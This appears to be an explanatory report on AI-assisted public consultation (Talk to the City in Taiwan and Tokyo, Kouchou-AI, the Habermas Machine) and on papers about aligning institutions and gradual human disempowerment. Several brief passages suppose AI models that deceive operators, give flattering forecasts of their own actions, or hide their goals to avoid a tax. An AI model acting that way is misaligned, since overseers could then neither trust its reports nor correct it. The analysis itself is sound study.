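Taiwan's 2023 consultation on generative AI came closer to a practical result. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology. It included face-to-face workshops in Taipei and Tainan, and Talk to the City produced a report in English and Mandarin. Tang told Turan that the ministry was using the workshop transcripts to align TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model, with a set of written principles. Nothing in the ministry's transcript of their conversation attributes this work to Talk to the City. Tang also said the ministry still relied heavily on people to read and summarise the material and could not import the workshop videos into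 the tool.

Tang also said the tool was "just a glorified focus group" unless it helped people find the source of their disagreements and identify statements that could bridge them.

A larger test in Taiwan followed in late 2023. More than 400 people attended five workshops on AI, organised by the Taiwan AI Academy, and contributed over 2,000 opinions. The resulting report identified concerns about society and culture that came up in several workshops, although none had culture as its set topic. Users told the institute and the ministry that Talk to the City conveyed more context than earlier tools. Turan and McKenzie do not name any policy that changed as a result of this test or the Michigan project.

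The Mina Foundation, which oversees a blockchain project, tried the tool on proposals for how to govern itself. The report was sparse because fewer than half of the members responded and many voted without giving reasons.

### Japan

Talk to the City spread furthest in Japan, where supporters call this kind of consultation "broad listening". Nishio's *TTTC* describes a May 2024 trial that used public comments on AI and copyright. The software extracted 5,957 opinions from 2,013 people and displayed them on a map.

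That same month, the AI engineer Takahiro Anno was preparing to run for governor of Tokyo. Nishio recalls in *Late May 2024, a turbulent time* that a fellow advocate of digital democracy mentioned the tool to Anno in a chat. Anno's team used it to map public opinion during the campaign and revised his manifesto in response to public suggestions. But the team also took proposals through GitHub, a site for collaborating on software, and Nishio's *Digest of Anno team blog in 2024 Tokyo gubernatorial election* does not link any revision to Talk to the City. According to the digest, Anno won 154,638 votes, or 2.3%.

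Nishio, who worked on the campaign, points out in *Putting a place where good discussions can take place after visualization* that people who had looked at the map had nowhere to meet and discuss it.

Broadcasters adopted the tool next. Nippon TV's programme *news zero* used it to map more than 38,000 social media posts about Japan's October 2024 lower house election, according to Nishio's *A Review of the House of Representatives Election Analysis in Broad Listening*. The map gave viewers a picture of the online debate, but people who post about politics are not a representative sample of voters.

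The clearest effect on a government came in Tokyo, after Anno had lost the election and become an adviser to the city's consultation on its long-term future. From late November 2024, the city asked people what they wanted Tokyo to be like in the 2050s, and one child under ten asked for shoes that float in the air. People could reply on X, through an online form, by email or by post, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *未来の東京へのアイデア 募集状況* (2024).

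Tokyo received 27,915 opinions and used AI to group, summarise and map them. *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening* lists Talk to the City among the methods. In slides for a national government council, *デジタル民主主義2.0に関する取組紹介*, Anno also credits it with a role in the city's strategy.

The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *ブロードリスニングによって集まった意見について* states that the city used this analysis to reorganise the policy areas in its draft strategy. It added a separate area for young people and divided several others, splitting "safety and security", for example, into urban resilience, disaster prevention, public order and medical care. The change is documented, but new headings do not show that the city spent its money differently. The city counted everyone who replied as a "Tokyo citizen", whether or not they lived in Tokyo.

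Japanese developers then built their own version, Kouchou-AI, which was released in March 2025 by Digital Democracy 2030, a project that Anno launched. Nishio, in *public information AI*, describes it as an open-source tool that draws on Talk to the City but suits the working practices of Japanese local governments and politicians. People who cannot program can upload a spreadsheet, and the software can pick out the densest groups of similar opinions. The developers planned a defence against organised groups that try to pose as the majority. Talk to the City is vulnerable to the same tactic because it puts the topics with the most claims first.

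## Can institutions be aligned, and would that make advanced AI safer?

The institute's case for its consultation tools contains two separate claims. The first is that AI can help institutions find out what people want and act on it. The second is that institutions improved in this way would reduce the danger from very capable AI. The first could be true even if the second is false. For example, a city might use AI to consult its residents well and give them the bus service they asked for, while a company elsewhere trains a model that deceives its operators.

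Deger Turan, the institute's former president, co-wrote two papers, one relevant to each claim. The earlier paper is about how to collect public wishes and turn them into decisions, and the later one is about why institutions might stop serving people even if AI models behave well.

### A matrix of what people want

Deliberative technology is software that helps many people exchange views and form considered judgments. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Konya, Turan and colleagues propose using it to steer both governments and AI systems by "the will of humanity". Following Thomas Hobbes, they define a person's will as the preferences about the future that the person still holds after deliberation and would act on. The will of humanity is the set of all individual wills. This definition excludes much of what companies measure, such as which posts someone lingers on while scrolling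 absent-mindedly.

The proposal represents this will as a matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each "item". An item describes a feature of a possible future, and can be a written wish, a moral principle or a virtual tour of a redesigned city, for example. Each cell records how well the item fits that person's will.

In this scheme, an alignment system is anything that uses the matrix to choose actions. It collects information about what people want, lists the possible actions, predicts the effects of each one, scores those effects against the matrix and carries out the action with the best score. A parliament does a rough version of this with elections, commissioned studies and votes. In an automated version, a language model would predict each action's outcome and rate, from −1 to 1, how well it fits each item in the matrix.

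The matrix is too large to fill in just by asking people. Konya and colleagues calculate that if everyone alive contributed one item and each judgment took ten seconds, humanity could spend a year doing nothing else and complete only 0.04% of the cells. AI would have to predict nearly all the rest from a small number of answers, and mistakes would be hard to notice because there would be no real answers to compare the predictions with.

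Combining the rows into one decision is harder still, and the paper leaves open which rule is right. To see why the rule matters, suppose the council in the earlier bus example can afford either later buses or reliable wheelchair ramps, and each of the three passengers scores both futures from −1 to 1.

| | Later buses | Reliable ramps |
|---|---|---|
| Shop worker | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Nurse | 0.9 | 0.1 |
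| Carer | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| People who prefer it | 2 | 1 |
| Total score | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Lowest score | −0.5 | 0.1 |

A majority vote chooses later buses, while adding up the scores or protecting whoever would fare worst chooses the ramps. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because the table already includes everyone's wishes. Adding the scores also assumes that 0.3 means the same to the shop worker and the nurse, and it rewards exaggeration. If the shop worker claims a score of 1 for later buses, later buses win by 1.4 to 1.3. Talk to the City mostly avoids the problem because it reports opinions and leaves the decision to someone else, but it makes a mild choice of this kind when it lists the topics with the most claims first.

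Konya and colleagues hope for a loop in which better AI improves deliberation and deliberation guides AI. In the weak form, which already exists, developers use new language models to summarise public discussions, and organisers have used such discussions to help write policies for AI. In the strong form, the model that people are trying to guide would predict the effects of its own actions, fill in missing opinions and score the results, so any improvement in the model would also improve the guidance.

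The paper presents the strong form as a conjecture and calls for experiments. An obvious weakness of the strong form is that a model with the wrong goal could give flattering forecasts of its own actions, and these would be harder to check the more capable the model was. Models would therefore need to be substantially aligned before the loop could improve their alignment.

### When institutions stop needing people

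*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the best reason to think that institutions matter to AI risk. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them, without a sudden takeover. Turan co-wrote the paper, which lists his affiliations as the AI Objectives Institute and Metaculus.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying, because institutions can't run without people. The need for workers to tax and soldiers to fight has given states reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and some may refuse. Firms need customers, who mostly get their money by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy,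 and about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that it does more than elections to keep institutions serving people.

AI could weaken all of these ties. If it does most of the work, governments will collect their taxes from AI profits and lose a reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the need for police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order. The paper compares governments in this future to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

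Aligned models would not necessarily prevent this, because people could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Suppose a firm asks for lower costs and its system replaces the staff, or a benefits office asks for quicker decisions and its system takes over from officials who used to make exceptions for hard cases. Firms that refused to do the same would lose business, and countries that refused would fall behind their rivals.

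One institution also cannot easily make up for the failure of another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing profits to lobby against the tax.

This argument supports the institute's interest in institutions but raises a problem for its main tool, Talk to the City, which helps people tell an institution what they want. If institutions listen mainly because they need people, a clearer message will do little once that need has gone. Kulveit and colleagues expect public consultations to lose some of their force as states rely less on human cooperation. They still recommend faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates to argue for people's interests, and better forecasting tools. They also suggest limits on what AI may decide or own,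 but expect these to be mostly stopgaps. In their view, nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan.

### Would democracy correct the problem?

In *Liberalism Forever*, a 2026 defence of markets and democracy, Goldstein and Salib think that this account underrates democracies' ability to correct themselves. If AI took most jobs, most voters would want redistribution, and politicians who wanted to stay in office would have to provide it. People would then have money to spend, so firms would keep making what people want even if machines did the work.

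They also reject the comparison with oil states. The theory behind it concerns income from abroad that a few people can collect, typically by selling state-owned oil. Income from AI would come from the domestic economy, and if private citizens owned the AI, the government would need them to keep it running and pay their taxes. If one company owned all of it, the majority could vote to tax or expropriate that company. Norway's government has a large oil income and still answers to its voters.

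They also don't accept that wages must collapse. Even if AI were better than people at everything, there might be so much valuable work that it would make sense to use AI for the most valuable tasks and hire people for others. They acknowledge that this could reverse if AI competed for scarce resources that people need to live.

The reply is more persuasive about poverty than about power. It assumes that elections will still decide who governs, but automated police and armies threaten that by making election results easier to ignore. Goldstein and Salib suggest that new technology might also give ordinary citizens more powerful weapons, and that AI systems with goals of their own might come into conflict with the leaders who rely on them. Both are possible, but democracy would not be secure if it depended on either.

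They call for institutions to adapt, perhaps radically. If AI systems could vote, for example, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters and win. They agree with Turan and his co-authors that institutions need work, but disagree about how likely those institutions are to fail.

One of their arguments also bears on the matrix of public will. Democracy can correct its mistakes even if voters do not know the best policy, as long as they notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. If that is the main benefit of democracy, protecting elections may matter more than measuring opinion in fine detail.

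Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline leave out conflict. They include plenty of feedback that worsens the decline and none that slows it, as if people would not organise against their loss of power. Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they expected companies and states to use their growing influence to weaken it. Jedlička also warns that the mere expectation of very advanced AI might cause severe social upheaval before the technology arrives. On this view, the decline is less certain than the scenarios suggest, but the alternative could be turmoil that makes careful public deliberation especially difficult.

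### Experiments on AI-assisted deliberation

The practical case for working on institutions is that people can start now. Tools such as Talk to the City are cheap, and participants can soon say whether a report has misrepresented them. Governments in Taiwan and Tokyo have been willing to try the software. Researchers have also tested whether AI can go beyond summarising opinions and help people who disagree reach common ground.

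The largest of these tests used Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a language model system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) reports on 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, who discussed divisive subjects in small groups, including Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage and universal childcare. Each person wrote an opinion, and the system drafted statements that the whole group might accept. Participants criticised the drafts, and the system revised them.

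Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues also found that sharing opinions alone did not have that effect, so the mediation itself seems to have helped.

In an earlier, more modest randomised trial, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*) gave one person in an online political argument an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The person could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed position on the policy. This is reassuring for anyone who worries that such assistants will manipulate people, but it also means that a politer argument may leave the disagreement unchanged.

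A third experiment comes from full-stack alignment, a research programme close to the institute's own. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to align AI systems and institutions at the same time. They argue that human values get lost as they pass up through layers of organisations. For example, someone wants meaningful connection with friends, but the recommendation software records engagement, the company counts daily users, and investors see quarterly revenue.

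They think the usual ways of recording values make this worse. A record of choices doesn't show whether a choice reflects a value or an addiction, and free text fills up with political slogans. The second complaint applies to Talk to the City, which reports what people wrote, including any slogans. They propose recording values in a more structured form that includes the reasons behind them.

In the experiment, a chatbot interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some began with a firm instruction, such as to tell her that the Bible forbids abortion. After further questions, they spoke of giving her a chance to consult trusted people with more life experience. Participants then judged whether moving from one value to another would make a person wiser, and the researchers used these judgments to identify the values the group considered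 wisest. In a representative sample, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

Edelman and colleagues would like to extend the approach to markets. An intermediary could bargain on behalf of thousands of customers and pay an AI company according to how much the customers' lives improved. Goodhart's law is a serious threat here, because a company paid according to a measure of flourishing has an incentive to raise the measure without improving lives. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the measure would have to withstand manipulation, and they describe their general approach as "still mostly theoretical".

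All three experiments measured what participants thought of a statement, a conversation or a procedure, not whether a government or company then made a better decision. *Computation and Deliberation*, a critique on the Communications of the ACM blog, accepts the Habermas Machine's results but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. People who work through a disagreement face to face may learn to trust one another, which a well-drafted statement cannot guarantee. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay about the same system, expresses hope that it could let more people take part on equal terms, but says that more technical, empirical and theoretical work is needed.

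### Obstacles to reform

An institution can run a good consultation and then ignore the results. Public opinion has influenced American policy on immigration, trade and climate change, but *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* finds that it has so far had little influence on the discussion about AI. AI companies have shown some interest in changing this. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about generative AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the programme, interviewed some of the teams, and found that the projects shared mostly unspoken assumptions. They encouraged other kinds of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. A company that pays for a consultation can also choose the questions and decide what to do with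 the answers.

Konya and colleagues reply that deliberation should be part of the decision itself. In a legislature, for instance, the results would have to reach representatives before they vote, in a form they could use. This would make the results harder to overlook, but representatives could still vote against them.

Any system that gives the public more influence over an institution takes some away from the people who run it, and the paper predicts that their resistance will be among the hardest problems. It proposes appealing to incentives that already exist. Politicians might adopt the tools if doing so helps them win re-election, and companies might if it helps them sell more. That could work in a competitive democracy or a competitive market, but it offers little where rulers do not face elections or a company has no serious rivals, which is where correction is most needed.

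Speed is another difficulty, because laws often take years to pass while AI companies release new models every few months. Edelman and colleagues propose AI representatives that would learn a population's values and negotiate on its behalf as quickly as other AI systems act. If a company's AI sought permits for a project that would displace thousands of people, the public's AI could demand changes before construction began. But people would then hand over another of their remaining roles in government. This could speed up the disempowerment that Turan and colleagues fear, unless people can understand what their AI representatives do and overrule them.

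If organisations are slow to put new models to use, there may be more time to reform institutions than you would expect from the pace of model releases. But those organisations are likely to be slow to reform too. A ministry that takes ten years to make good use of a language model may take just as long to change how it consults the public.

### The limits of better institutions

Improving institutions does the least for AI safety when a model itself has dangerous goals. Even a government that understood its citizens perfectly could not make such a model safe by consulting them. Someone would still have to discover what the model's goals are and how to change them, and the institute leaves that work to others.

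Better institutions could still reduce the danger from AI. They could require tests before a model's release, pay for research, or stop a company from deploying a system that its own engineers distrust. They could also make it easier for rival companies or countries to agree to slow down. These benefits would be larger if the main danger were reckless competition or the gradual loss of human influence. But they depend on competent regulation and enforceable agreements, which need much more than an accurate summary of public opinion. The public may also want the wrong thing, for example if a risky system is popular because it is cheap and useful.

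To link public will directly to AI safety, Konya and colleagues suggest that governments could tax AI systems in proportion to how far their effects depart from what people want. Companies would then earn more by building systems that serve the public. This proposal applies the pollution tax from the institute's economic argument to AI, and it has the same weakness, because a model that is good at hiding its goals would also be good at avoiding the tax.
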